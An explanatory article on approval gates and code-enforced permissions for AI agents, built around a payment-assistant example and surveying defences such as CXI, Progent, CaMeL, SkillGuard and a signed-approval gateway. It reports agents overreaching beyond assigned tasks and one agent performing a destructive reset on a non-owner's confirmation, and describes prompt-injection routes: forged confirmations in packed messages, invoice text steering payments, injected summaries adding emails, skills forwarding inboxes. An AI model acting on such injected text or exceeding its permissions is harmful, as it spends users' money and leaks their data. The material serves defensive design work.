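Wang and colleagues built a test called ClosureBench to study what happens when facts change after an approval. They took 13 recorded actions, added invented dependencies, and changed some of the facts or permissions before the action ran. A gate that relied on the earlier approval let an unauthorised action through in 702 of 936 cases. The cases were designed to make old approvals invalid, so this figure doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. Their own system let none through. It cancels an approval even when a fact changes and then returns to its original value. Most companies would want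 someone to look again if a supplier's account number changed twice in an hour, though the same rule may seem excessive for a price.

Each approval in their system covers one execution, so the agent cannot reuse an earlier approval for a second payment. Withdrawing an approval prevents any later use of it but can't recover money already sent. These rules depend on a technical link between the approval and one exact action.

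### The payment example in three versions

In the first version, the employee knows every detail in advance and sends the itemised list that ends with "I confirm". If this employee is allowed to make payments, the amount hasn't changed and nobody has paid the invoice yet, the yes meets most of the conditions. It may not meet the condition that the employee has seen the facts, because the employee typed the details but hasn't seen what the agent is about to do with them. If the employee mistyped the account number, the confirmation repeats the error. A second look at the transfer might catch it, particularly if the screen also shows the account holder's name from the bank. A company that wants confirmations to catch mistakes should therefore ask again, but one that only wants proof that the employee intended the payment could accept the message, as long as its software can establish that the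 employee wrote the last line.

In another version, the employee asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice and adds "I confirm" without knowing the amount. The assistant looks it up and finds £480. The employee confirmed before anyone had seen that figure, so the confirmation alone can't have approved it. If the employee had written "up to £500", the assistant could pay £480 without asking about the price. For £560, it would have to ask about the extra £60, but not which supplier the employee meant. Wang and colleagues call this bounded authority. In their example, an $80 fare falls within a $100 cap and needs no new decision about the price, but a $120 fare does. A price cap covers only the price, so if the invoice shows a different bank account from the one on file, the employee needs to approve that separately.

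In the last version, the employee writes that Maria in accounts has already approved the payment. The assistant has only the employee's claim, not an approval from Maria herself. If the employee is entitled to approve the payment, the assistant can ask the employee and doesn't need Maria's approval. If only Maria is entitled to approve it, the assistant needs to ask her or find a record she created, such as an approval in the accounting system, that refers to this invoice and this amount.

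Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a customer asked to cancel a flight, citing approval from an earlier support representative. An agent without their system misjudged the age of the booking, decided that it qualified for a refund and cancelled it. With the system, the agent found that the booking was ineligible and did not cancel it. The system did not need to check whether the earlier approval was real, because a representative's approval could not have overridden the eligibility rule. Checking the rule first will often remove the need to investigate a claimed approval.

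### How much advance consent should count

Researchers disagree about whether an early yes should count as approval. Accepting it spares the employee a repeated question, but the employee can't have considered anything the agent discovers later. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything important could still change or be discovered between the yes and the action.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for voice agents, sets a fairly strict standard. If an agent is instructed to explain an action or get explicit confirmation before proceeding, it must look up the details, stop, and wait for the caller's answer before doing anything costly or irreversible. Looking up the details and acting on them in the same turn is a violation, and so is telling the caller afterwards. By this standard, the payment assistant could not treat an earlier "I confirm"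 as permission to look up the plumber's invoice and pay it straight away.

The benchmark allows some advance consent. If a caller explicitly requests an action and already knows roughly how the costs work, the agent may proceed without stating an exact amount that it can't yet know. If the instructions don't require explicit confirmation, a clear request is enough. An agent may also tell a caller that there should be no fee and then act, as long as that turns out to be true. If the caller is charged after all, correcting the mistake afterwards doesn't make the consent valid, because the caller agreed to an action that was expected to be free.

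Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios, five times each, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the agents kept to their instructions. It found policy violations in an average of 53% of conversations for systems that convert speech to text, reason over the text and convert the reply back to speech, and 78% for models that take in and produce speech directly. These figures cover every kind of policy violation, so the share that involved a missing confirmation could be much smaller. Systems that give up early also look better on this measure. The system with the lowest violation rate, 28%, completed only 66% of its conversations.

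Asking for approval carries a particular risk on the telephone, because the agent may fail to handle the answer. Five of the seven speech-to-text systems often went silent after a very short reply from the caller. In the worst, 395 of 1,065 conversations ended in silence, and 43% of those silences, or about one conversation in six overall, followed a short reply that began with a word such as "yes", "no" or "OK". Not all of these replies approved an action, but each yes-or-no question that a gate adds creates another chance of this failure. Agents also lose points on the benchmark for asking again for information they already have, so they can't score well by confirming everything.

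*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) relies more on what users say, but only for some purposes. It turns a company's policy into a flowchart. After each user message, a second model works out which step the conversation has reached and tells the agent what to do next. This model accepts the user's messages as evidence of choices and consent, but only tool results as evidence of facts and eligibility. An employee can therefore say which invoice to pay and agree to pay it, but the agent must check the company's records to confirm that the invoice is unpaid. If the employee says that Maria has approved the payment, the agent would have to look that up too, because it is a factual claim under this rule.

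Whether an early yes counts depends on the order of steps in the flowchart. One of the policies, for a telecom company, sets out how to collect an overdue bill. The agent checks that the bill is overdue, sends the customer a payment request, waits for the customer to accept it, takes the payment, and then checks that the bill is marked as paid. A customer who opens with "yes, charge me" has not accepted the request, because it doesn't exist yet. If the policy has no step for accepting a request, the second model might treat the same words as consent. It also has to interpret free text, so the format of the message could influence its decision.

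Kang and colleagues tested the approach on simulated customer-service tasks and measured how often an agent based on GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts at a task. The average rate across three industries rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the policy has many steps in a fixed order and the rate rose from 19% to 61%. In retail it rose from 60% to 61%, which could easily be chance. They also tested the agent against simulated users who lied about their eligibility to get a forbidden change. These users succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against the guided agent and 20% against the unguided one. That test had only 20 tasks with four attempts at each, but we would expect this result if the guided agent stops accepting users' claims as facts.

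The reported overhead is in money and time rather than in questions to the user. The second model ran 7 to 12 times per task and cost $0.34 to $0.56, and conversations took about five and a half times as long. It also blocks an unauthorised change only once, explains what is missing, and then stops blocking until the user's next message. An agent that tried again could still make the change, so a payment company would need stricter enforcement.

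Wang and colleagues have the strictest rule for the final yes. A program separate from the agent displays the exact action, its arguments and any consequences that need approval, such as a charge or refund. The user must reply with the single word CONFIRM. The program treats any other reply, even an ordinary yes, as conversation, and the action doesn't run. A packed conversation can't supply this confirmation, whatever its layout, because the display it has to answer hasn't appeared yet. The system does remember details from earlier instructions, such as which flight the user chose and how much they were willing to pay, so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

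They compared this system with an unguarded agent on airline and retail tasks, using three models. The number of tasks with at least one unsafe change fell from 75 to 8, out of 492. The share of tasks completed stayed the same or rose in five of the six combinations of model and industry, so the improvement didn't come from agents refusing to act. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol judged which changes were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements. The customers were simulated, and a model probably follows an instruction to type one exact word more reliably than people do. A button would remove that difficulty for real users.

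The live tests measured the extra work in tokens, so they don't show how many more questions each customer had to answer. The retail policy already required an explicit yes before any change, so many of the confirmations would have happened anyway. One recorded airline conversation needed two confirmations. The customer, who had asked to confirm each step separately, first paid $396 for a cabin upgrade and then received $510 back for changing to a direct flight.

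In ClosureBench, the number of questions needed depended on the design. With up to four answers from the user, the full system reached the correct outcome without an unsafe action in 91.7% of cases. A version that asked about every missing item, including those it could have worked out from another answer, did so in 69.4%. A version that discarded all earlier approvals and started again did so in 25%, and in only 75% even with 16 answers. The artificial cases contain far more dependencies than paying a plumber's bill does, so the percentages won't carry over to such tasks. But they show that a strict gate can ask fewer questions if it keeps track of what the user has already decided.

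For a bank transfer, the strict final confirmation seems justified, because the money is hard to recover and the employee needs only a few seconds to read a payee and an amount. If a company finds thirty such confirmations a week too many, it would do better to allow small payments to approved suppliers in advance than to accept "I confirm" inside a message, though somebody must be willing to write that rule.

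### What happened when users wrote the rules

Yan tested whether people without a software background would write such rules for themselves, and whether the rules would protect them. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a requested airport ride, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

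One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the last group chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first, or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

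| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules faced fewer questions than those who approved every action, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

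The main explanation is which rules people chose. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the same person later, when the assistant has already proposed something specific and plausible. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 went to a participant for approval, and participants explicitly approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 went ahead in total.

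Participants had some reason to avoid firmer rules. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "always allow it" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. In 66 of the 140 cases, participants had given different answers to two sample questions about the same category, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. But broad categories don't fully explain the preference for "ask". For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", even though the assistant never needed such information and a "never" rule wouldn't have interfered with its tasks. They couldn't have known in advance that they wouldn't need an exception.

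Why this group approved more often is harder to explain. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see questions about it, so the remaining questions went to people who were more open to the action. That could explain part of the high approval rate but not the overall result, because the 40% figure for overreach blocked includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Some people also changed their minds. In 56 cases, participants were asked during the day about a kind of action for which they had earlier answered "never" to a sample question, and they approved 24 of these actions. The study did not collect their reasons.

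The recruitment also has a weakness, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added people only to the group that wrote rules. Among the original participants alone, the difference between writing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but the rule-writing group had only 16 people.

Not all 133 approvals were failures of consent. All 31 participants in this group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Someone who sees an offer of travel insurance for $12 and accepts it has given a valid yes by the conditions above, even if the original task didn't mention insurance. The study measured how well each design kept the assistant to its original tasks, and participants had no real money at stake. The approvals are still a problem for a company that uses confirmations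 to hold an agent to a fixed job, because the agent needed only a person's yes to take the extra action.

People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that its permissions work. Yan suggests that before users choose an "ask" rule, they should see which future actions would require their approval. After a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the software could also propose a narrower rule that allows messages to that recipient but still asks about new recipients.

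The payment company can apply the same idea to its own rules. An "ask" rule makes sense when the employee will know something at the time of payment that nobody knows today, such as whether the plumber finished the job. If the company already knows it would never pay an unlisted supplier, it should forbid the payment rather than rely on a busy employee to say no.

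## Enforcing permissions in code instead of in the prompt

A company that has decided never to pay an unlisted supplier can put that rule in the model's instructions or in code that runs before each transfer. Instructions do help. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave models a choice between an authorised action and an unauthorised one whose details came from text that an attacker could have written. Adding the policy to the prompt reduced unauthorised choices from 196 to 67 out of 300 for open-weight models, and from 85 out of 400 to zero for hosted commercial models.

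That zero comes from one run with particular models, and the next model update could change it, so it is a weak reason to leave the rule in the prompt. When Santos-Grueiro put a check in code behind the models, none of the unauthorised actions ran, whichever model had proposed them.

### Why the wording stops mattering

Like the simple ask rule, a stricter check in the harness can work without the employee's message. It uses the tool's name, the arguments, the caller's identity and the company's records. If a paragraph and a packed conversation both lead the model to request the same £480 transfer, the check returns the same result.

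The message can still affect which call the model makes. A packed conversation might lead the model to skip asking for confirmation, pick the wrong invoice or do nothing. But no wording can get a forbidden payment through, because every call that would make that payment fails the check. The check might not stop the model from paying the wrong invoice, since that payment may also be permitted.

This assumes that every transfer goes through the check. If the assistant also has a shell, it might contact the bank directly, and a rule attached to the transfer tool would never run. The caller's identity and the records also have to come from outside the conversation. If the transfer tool had a "confirmed" argument that the model filled in, the employee's wording would again affect the decision, through a field that looks like reliable data.

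### Moving a rule out of the prompt

Suppose the payment assistant's instructions contain these rules:

- Only payments staff may order a payment.
- Pay only approved suppliers, and only unpaid invoices.
- Payments over £2,000 need approval from two managers.
- Don't pay for work that seems unfinished.

In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) keep a rule in the prompt unless it meets four conditions for becoming code. A program must be able to decide whether the rule is satisfied, and there must be lasting evidence that the program can look up. The rule must apply at a boundary between two stages of the work, where a check could go. Finally, the code must preserve the rule's whole meaning if its sentence is deleted from the prompt.

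"Pay only approved suppliers" passes all four questions, because a program can look up the supplier in the approved supplier file just before the transfer. "Don't pay for work that seems unfinished" fails the first. The company could replace it with a rule that a program can check, such as requiring an employee to have marked the job complete in the accounts. But that rule is narrower, and would allow payment of an invoice that mentions a second visit next week if the job was already marked complete. The original sentence should therefore stay in the prompt even after the check is added.

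Rules that pass become one of four kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Payment example |
|---|---|
| A single fact | The invoice's status is "unpaid" |
| Membership of a set | The payee is on the approved list |
| A count | The accounts hold at least two managers' approvals |
| A permission | The caller belongs to the payments staff |

Huang and colleagues claim that any rule a program can decide reduces to one of these without loss, but they don't prove it. A rule that compares two values, such as the transfer amount and the invoice amount, fits only loosely under "a single fact". The list is still useful for finding the checkable part of a vague instruction.

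A permission check must rely on evidence that the agent can't create or change. StateGate keeps the agent's account of its progress separate from the official record, which only the surrounding program can change. For payments, the managers' approvals belong in a table that the assistant can read but not edit. StateGate also tests its own checks by tampering with simulated evidence to see whether each check reports an error. A payments team could do the same by marking Harbour Plumbing as unapproved in a test copy of the supplier file and confirming that the transfer is blocked.

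One reason to move rules into code is that even a small chance of breaking each rule adds up over many rules. If a model follows each of ten instructions 98% of the time, independently, it follows all ten in about 82% of runs. If each check in code fails with probability δ, m independent checks all work with probability (1 − δ)^m, which is about 99% for ten checks that each fail once in a thousand runs. Huang and colleagues assume that a model's compliance falls as its context grows, but that δ stays the same. Their claim of perfect compliance comes from setting δ to zero, which no real system achieves.

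The StateGate experiment offers little support for claims about permissions, because its result concerns skipped steps rather than attacks or unauthorised actions. Its single task was a code audit with a hidden login flaw, and only the agent under StateGate completed every stage and found the flaw. In a rival set-up that relied on the agent's own reports of progress within each stage, the agent decompiled 25,232 files but analysed only 19.

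### The payment rule as a policy

The transfer tool in this version takes an invoice number as well as the supplier, account and amount. The rule might look like this:

```
before make_transfer(supplier_id, account, amount, invoice_id):

    caller   = user logged in to this session    # not taken from the chat
    supplier = supplier_file[supplier_id]
    invoice  = accounts[invoice_id]

    DENY if supplier or invoice is missing
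    DENY if caller is not in payments_staff              # permission
    DENY if supplier is not in approved_suppliers        # membership
    DENY if invoice.status is not "unpaid"               # fact
    DENY if invoice.supplier_id is not supplier_id
    DENY if account is not supplier.account
    DENY if amount is not invoice.amount
    DENY if amount > 2000
         and manager_approvals(invoice_id) < 2           # count

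    otherwise ASK caller to approve this transfer

any tool without a rule: DENY
```

First, an employee writes in ordinary prose that the plumber's bill has come and asks the assistant to pay it. The model looks up the supplier and the invoice, then calls the tool with Harbour Plumbing's number, its account, £480 and the invoice number. None of the DENY lines applies, so the harness asks the employee to approve the transfer.

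Next, the employee sends a packed conversation containing the same details, a question that appears to come from the assistant, and a yes. Even if the model calls the tool immediately, the arguments are the same, so the harness still prompts the employee to approve the transfer.

The packed version of a request to pay a £2,400 invoice might add that two managers have already agreed. The code counts the approvals recorded in the accounts and finds none, so it denies the transfer, as it would for a prose request. If the managers had approved the transfer in the accounts, both versions would reach the ASK line.

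The comparisons with company records also catch some of the model's own mistakes. If a crowded message leads the model to copy one digit of the account number wrongly, the transfer fails. But if the model chooses last month's unpaid invoice from the same plumber, that invoice passes every test, so the person who answers the ASK has to catch the mistake.

### Where text gets back in

If a tool accepts free-text arguments, their wording can again affect whether a permission check works. For an email tool, code can restrict recipients to an approved list, but it can't reliably detect whether the body reveals confidential information.

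Shell commands are worse, because a single line can read files, install software and contact a server. In *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a second model examines each command and any scripts it uses, and lists the permissions they require. Code then compares that list with the policy, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. This is safer than letting every command through, but the decision again depends on a model's reading of text. The second model could have the same trouble with shell commands as the classifiers in *ToolRosetta*, though nobody appears to have tested this.

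Santos-Grueiro avoids interpreting raw commands where possible by having the model propose one of a fixed set of intentions, for which trusted code writes the actual command. For a change to a software project, a program works out exactly which files would change and how, and the policy authorises that result rather than the text of the proposal. This requires separate code for every kind of content, so a company that only needs an agent to pay bills would do better to remove the agent's access to the shell.

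When a rule depends on a judgement, such as whether the plumber did a good job, the employee still makes that judgement at the ASK line. If the model filled in a field called "work_satisfactory" instead, the rule would depend on the model's opinion, and this would be harder to see.

### Checking where each value came from

The payment policy compares the amount with the invoice in the accounts. If the assistant enters invoices from documents that suppliers send, both figures come from an outsider, so a match proves very little. The code needs to check where each value came from as well as the value itself.

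Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, treats a field as protected if it selects, authorises or changes the action. This includes the choice of tool, the recipient and any approval. The developer must classify every field in advance, and CXI rejects calls with unclassified fields. Applied to the payment assistant, the scheme might look like this:

| Field | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
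| Choice of tool | The company's tool list and the employee's task |
| Supplier and account | The supplier file |
| Amount | The invoice figure, after trusted code has validated it for this field |
| Approval | A record in the accounts, never the word "approved" in a document |
| Code or commands, if a tool accepts them | Authorisation of their exact effect |
| Note on the payment | None, as long as nothing later treats it as an instruction |

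The amount is an example of a protected field that can take outside information. The model may find £480 on the invoice, but trusted code must check that figure, perhaps against the purchase order, before releasing it for that field alone. The assistant can't then reuse the released value as an account number or as evidence of approval.

CXI also tracks what influenced a choice. If a line on an invoice led the agent to choose a supplier, the choice came from the invoice, even if the account number exactly matches the supplier file. CXI accepts a protected value only if everything that may have influenced it had permission to do so, and at least one trusted source authorises that exact value. If the record of influences is missing or out of date, the call fails.

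Correct fields aren't enough either. An email from a supplier might prompt the agent to repeat a payment it has already made, with every argument correct. CXI therefore requires a separate, single-use permission for the action to happen at all. The full sequence has six steps:

1. Put the proposed action into a standard form.
2. Check the source of each protected field.
3. Check the exact effect of any code, command or similar content.
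4. Find a permission for this action to happen now.
5. Use up that permission.
6. Run the action through the controlled tool.

A failure at any step stops the call.

For this scheme, Santos-Grueiro assumes that an attacker can write documents, emails and logs but not the user's own request. That assumption fails when a packed message includes someone else's text, such as a supplier's email that an employee pastes into the chat. To prevent this, the application could provide a separate box for pasted material and attachments, so that the harness can label them as outside text.

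In 192 constructed cases, checking only that a call had the right fields and data types let unauthorised values through every time. CXI let none through and still admitted every legitimate call. Both its main checks seem necessary. The complete system stopped all 20 designed attacks, while an approximation that tracked the source of each argument stopped 12 and a version without the single-use permission stopped 10.

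In the larger live test, Santos-Grueiro gave agents 400 coding tasks and observed no unauthorised field, effect or action getting through. Even if the tasks were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The policy also defines what counts as unauthorised, so a mistake in it might not show up as a failure.

The agents completed 231 of the 400 tasks safely, or 58%. In 73 others, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed change wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, the change was authorised and ran but didn't accomplish the task. Santos-Grueiro doesn't report how many of the same tasks an agent without the gate would have completed, so we don't know how much CXI reduces task completion. The most direct sign of a reduction is the 61 unauthorised cases, about 15%, though some of those changes may have deserved refusal. A separate run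 on AgentDojo had 199 safe completions in 720 episodes, but this total combines six different conditions, so it doesn't clearly show the effect of CXI on completion.

### Four conditions for carrying out what the user meant

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out what a complete defence would have to achieve. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but it is useful for finding what a permission policy leaves out. Under attack, an agent carries out the user's intent only if four conditions hold:

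- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: information reaches only the places it is allowed to go.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant or manipulative text in the material doesn't change the agent's decision.
- Tool integrity: each tool does what it claims to do and nothing else.

CXI mainly protects instruction integrity. It covers only part of data flow integrity, because it tracks whether an outsider could have influenced a value but not whether the value is secret. A confidential figure could still end up in a harmless-looking note to a supplier.

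It isn't meant to address the other two. Urgent language in an invoice might persuade the assistant to pay it before older bills, and every payment could still be within the rules. Or the company might install a faulty or malicious bank connector that receives a correct, approved transfer and then does something else. The second problem is plausible, since Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on packages for agents that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

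They express judgment integrity as an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must consider, J is the agent's decision, and δ is an addition to the material that shouldn't affect the right answer. The flip rate measures a closely related failure, in which the layout of q, rather than the contents of d, changes the decision.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions together are sufficient, because an attacker must corrupt the agent's reasoning, the construction of a call or the call's execution. This argument covers only attacks. All four conditions may still hold when the agent pays the wrong plumber by mistake.

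### Progent, CaMeL and SkillGuard

A hand-written policy works for a single payment tool, but a general assistant has too many possible tasks for anyone to write a policy for each. Researchers have tried several ways of dividing the policy writing between developers and models.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules much like the payment policy above. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Forbid rules take priority, and a call that matches no rule fails. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Code then checks whether a change needs approval.

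A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. This comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the policy permits transfers up to £500 and the model proposes lowering the limit to £480, the change takes effect at once. If the model proposes raising it to £1,000, the solver can find a transfer that only the new policy would allow, such as £750, so the change needs approval.

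Progent's weak point for packed requests is the initial policy, because a model writes it after reading the user's message. Shi and colleagues assume that this message is benign. If it contains a false claim that the payment limit is higher and the model accepts the claim, the code will enforce the wrong limit every time. Progent also supports fixed rules written by people. A policy written for a single task can't allow what those rules forbid, so a company's payment limits belong in the fixed rules.

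CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps outside text from reaching the model that plans the work. This model receives the user's instruction and writes a Python program containing the tool calls (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A second model, which has no access to the tools, processes emails and other untrusted material. Text injected into this material can alter a value or affect which existing branch of the program runs, but it can't add a tool call. Each value also carries labels for its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a CaMeL policy as a Python function that takes the proposed call, its arguments and these labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

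This protection depends on separating instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of several agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which one agent inserted a summary of database records into its instruction to another. The second agent's planner treated an attacker's text in the summary as part of the instruction and added an email to its plan. Their remedy was to send instructions and data through separate channels. A message that combines a request with a pasted invoice would probably cause the same problem for a single CaMeL agent, and the same remedy should work.

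SkillGuard controls skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting to the web, and any limits on them. Before a tool runs, code translates the call into a permission and checks it against the list. SkillGuard's set of possible permissions seems broad enough, since it covered 1,407 of the 1,408 resources that researchers found a sample of 1,260 published skills using.

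| System | Who writes the policy | Attack success without and with it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model for each task, with optional fixed rules written by people | 39.9% and 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% and 3.9% on ASB, another set of agent attacks | Bad choices among permitted actions, and harmful text in replies |
| CaMeL | A model plans the calls; developers write policies for the tools | 12.9% and 0.2% in a test with several agents | Distorted judgements, malicious tools, and outside text presented as an instruction |
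| SkillGuard | A skill's author, though researchers wrote the lists in the test | 35.3% and 20.7% for disguised attacks; 36.7% and 18.0% for obvious ones | Misuse of permissions that the skill legitimately needs |

The tests used different attacks and models and measured different parts of each design, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. The CaMeL agents had no security policies, so the fall to 0.2% came from separating the planner from the data. In Progent's test, the approver accepted every request to loosen the policy, so the low attack rate didn't depend on a careful person rejecting requests. The initial policies alone had reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

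The higher rate of attacks that still succeed against SkillGuard shows the limit of broad permissions. One skill needed permission to send email, and an attacker used that permission to forward the whole inbox. Another attack changed words in a document that the skill was allowed to edit. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting network permissions to particular sites, which would help against some attacks like the first but not those like the second. They approved every permission on a skill's list automatically, so a real user who refused suspicious requests might stop more attacks.

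### The work of writing policies and the tasks they break

The main objection to enforcing permissions in code is that policies take too much work and get in the way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the first point about Progent, arguing that its guarantees depend on policies that people write by hand and often get wrong. It also warns that malicious tool results could cause an automatic update to loosen the policy. Progent's current solver check addresses this risk, provided the approver doesn't accept everything.

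Santos-Grueiro's own figures support the complaint about errors. The policies for 24 tools had to classify 149 fields and came with 141 tests. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including fields that accepted approval in ordinary language and free-text slots that were too broad. The system's designer made these mistakes, so an ordinary developer should expect to make some too. Qu and colleagues think writing a policy for every tool becomes impractical when an agent draws on a large public collection of tools.

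Having a model write the policy saves labour but gives less certainty than writing it by hand. On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, which seems manageable. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before, but ran their main tests with GPT-4o, now an old model.

SkillGuard gives the clearest before-and-after figures for broken tasks. Completed tasks fell from 108 to 100 out of 124 (87.1% to 80.6%). All eight lost tasks came from one agent, Codex CLI, which went from 40 to 32 out of 41. The other two agents completed as many as before. Pan and colleagues suggest that some skills needed permissions missing from their lists. These runs all contained a disguised attack, so the loss on ordinary work could be different.

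Refusals also affected the agents' speed differently. Codex CLI tended to make a new plan after a refusal, and its average time rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Claude Code tended to stop, and its average fell from 338 to 193 seconds. The three agents used an average of 24.7% more tokens with SkillGuard. A clear error message may reduce wasted effort. By default, Progent returns the reason it blocked a call, with a request to continue the user's task by other means.

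The disagreement about CaMeL is over which tasks people want done. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call the downside comparatively modest. Qu and colleagues argue that planning without access to outside text severely restricts an agent when its next step depends on what it reads. Both views can be right because tasks differ in how much can be planned in advance. Paying an invoice follows the same steps every time, so a planner can write them down before it knows the amount. A request to "deal with whatever is in Alice's email" tells the planner almost nothing about which steps it will need.

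The objection is therefore strong for a general assistant with hundreds of tools but weak for the payment assistant, whose rule has eight DENY lines and relies on records the company needs anyway. A company with a broader assistant could write such rules only for the tools that spend money, delete things or contact outsiders. It should also log every refusal and have someone review the log regularly, because repeated refusals of legitimate payments usually mean that a rule is wrong or a supplier's record is out of date.

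## Showing the real action and tying the approval to it

The payment policy in the previous section ends by asking the employee to approve the transfer. This step is useful only if the agent can't answer for the employee and the approval covers exactly the transfer that then runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* tests approval steps against these two requirements, and many existing designs fail one or the other.

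An agent can ask for approval carefully and still get it from the wrong person. In one incident that the paper cites, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner but could reply in the conversation where the agent asked.

An approval can also be too vague. An employee might approve "the plumber's payment" on a screen whose text the model wrote, while the tool call contains a different account number. Or the approval might cover a whole session, which leaves the agent free to change the amount afterwards.

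### The rule in payment law

A confirmation question is useless if the agent can answer it itself. A bank's login code can fail in a similar way. Banks ask for a code as well as a password because a thief who has one may not have the other, but the code adds nothing if a customer types both into the same fake website.

Under a 2018 European Commission regulation, the code that authorises a remote payment must be specific to one amount and one payee. The customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. A thief who obtains the code therefore can't use it for another payment.

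For a bank transfer, the payee and amount are most of what matters. An email also has copied recipients, attachments and a body, so the researchers extend the rule to every argument of a tool call. They then divide their two requirements into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, alter or replay the approval |
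| Effect binding | The action that runs is the one the person approved, and their signature covers it |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires, and allows at most one execution |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the approval screen from the action itself, and different actions never look the same |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify that the person's device signed this approval |
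| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the person approved, up to a fixed limit, number of uses and expiry date |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get a yes by asking over and over |

The agent can reach its memory, its tools, the chat and the machine it runs on. A secret code stored on that machine therefore doesn't make an approval independent of the agent, even if the person has to enter the code separately. The seven properties cover only some of what makes an approval valid, and they can't stop someone from approving a harmful action that the screen shows accurately.

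### From a tool call to a signed approval

To test these properties, the researchers built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU). It runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for services such as the bank and the mailbox, so the agent can't use them directly. The agent has only a token for submitting tool calls. The researchers credit earlier designs, including one from Microsoft, with the central idea.

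Suppose the payment assistant calls the transfer tool for Harbour Plumbing's invoice. The gateway puts the call into canonical form, which is one standard description of an action, the same however the request was written. A simplified version might look like this:

```
{"account":"40118752","amount_pence":48000,"currency":"GBP",
 "invoice_id":"HP-207","supplier_id":"harbour-plumbing",
 "tool":"make_transfer"}
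```

ASU always puts the fields in the same order with the same spacing, and writes email addresses in lower case and file paths in full. Each tool has a fixed list of fields, and the gateway refuses a call with an unknown field or more than one amount. The full description includes the user, the session, the agent, and the times of issue and expiry, so it identifies this particular request.

As in the payment policy, the employee's message plays no part, so an "I confirm" inside it has nowhere to go.

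The gateway next computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the description. If Δ is the description and JCS is the standard way of writing it out, the digest is:

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

SHA-256 is a public function that turns an input into a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing a single digit of the input gives an unrelated one. There are about 10^77 possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptions that share one.

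The amount is in whole pence because software can write decimals in different ways. Microsoft's toolkit follows the conventions of one programming language, and a checker written in another language would have computed a different digest for three of five sample decimals. A mismatch can't let a wrong payment through, but it could block a correct one.

The gateway's policy then allows the call, denies it or requires approval, for example because the payee is new or the amount is large. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request. The agent doesn't see the approval question and can't use the identifier to answer it.

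The employee opens the approval page on their phone, directly from the gateway. Trusted code draws a card from the stored description, showing the payee, account and amount as the tool will use them. The title lists every recipient. The card marks hidden characters, flags shortened text, and keeps agent-chosen names separate from its own labels. Any explanation from the agent appears in a closed box labelled as untrusted.

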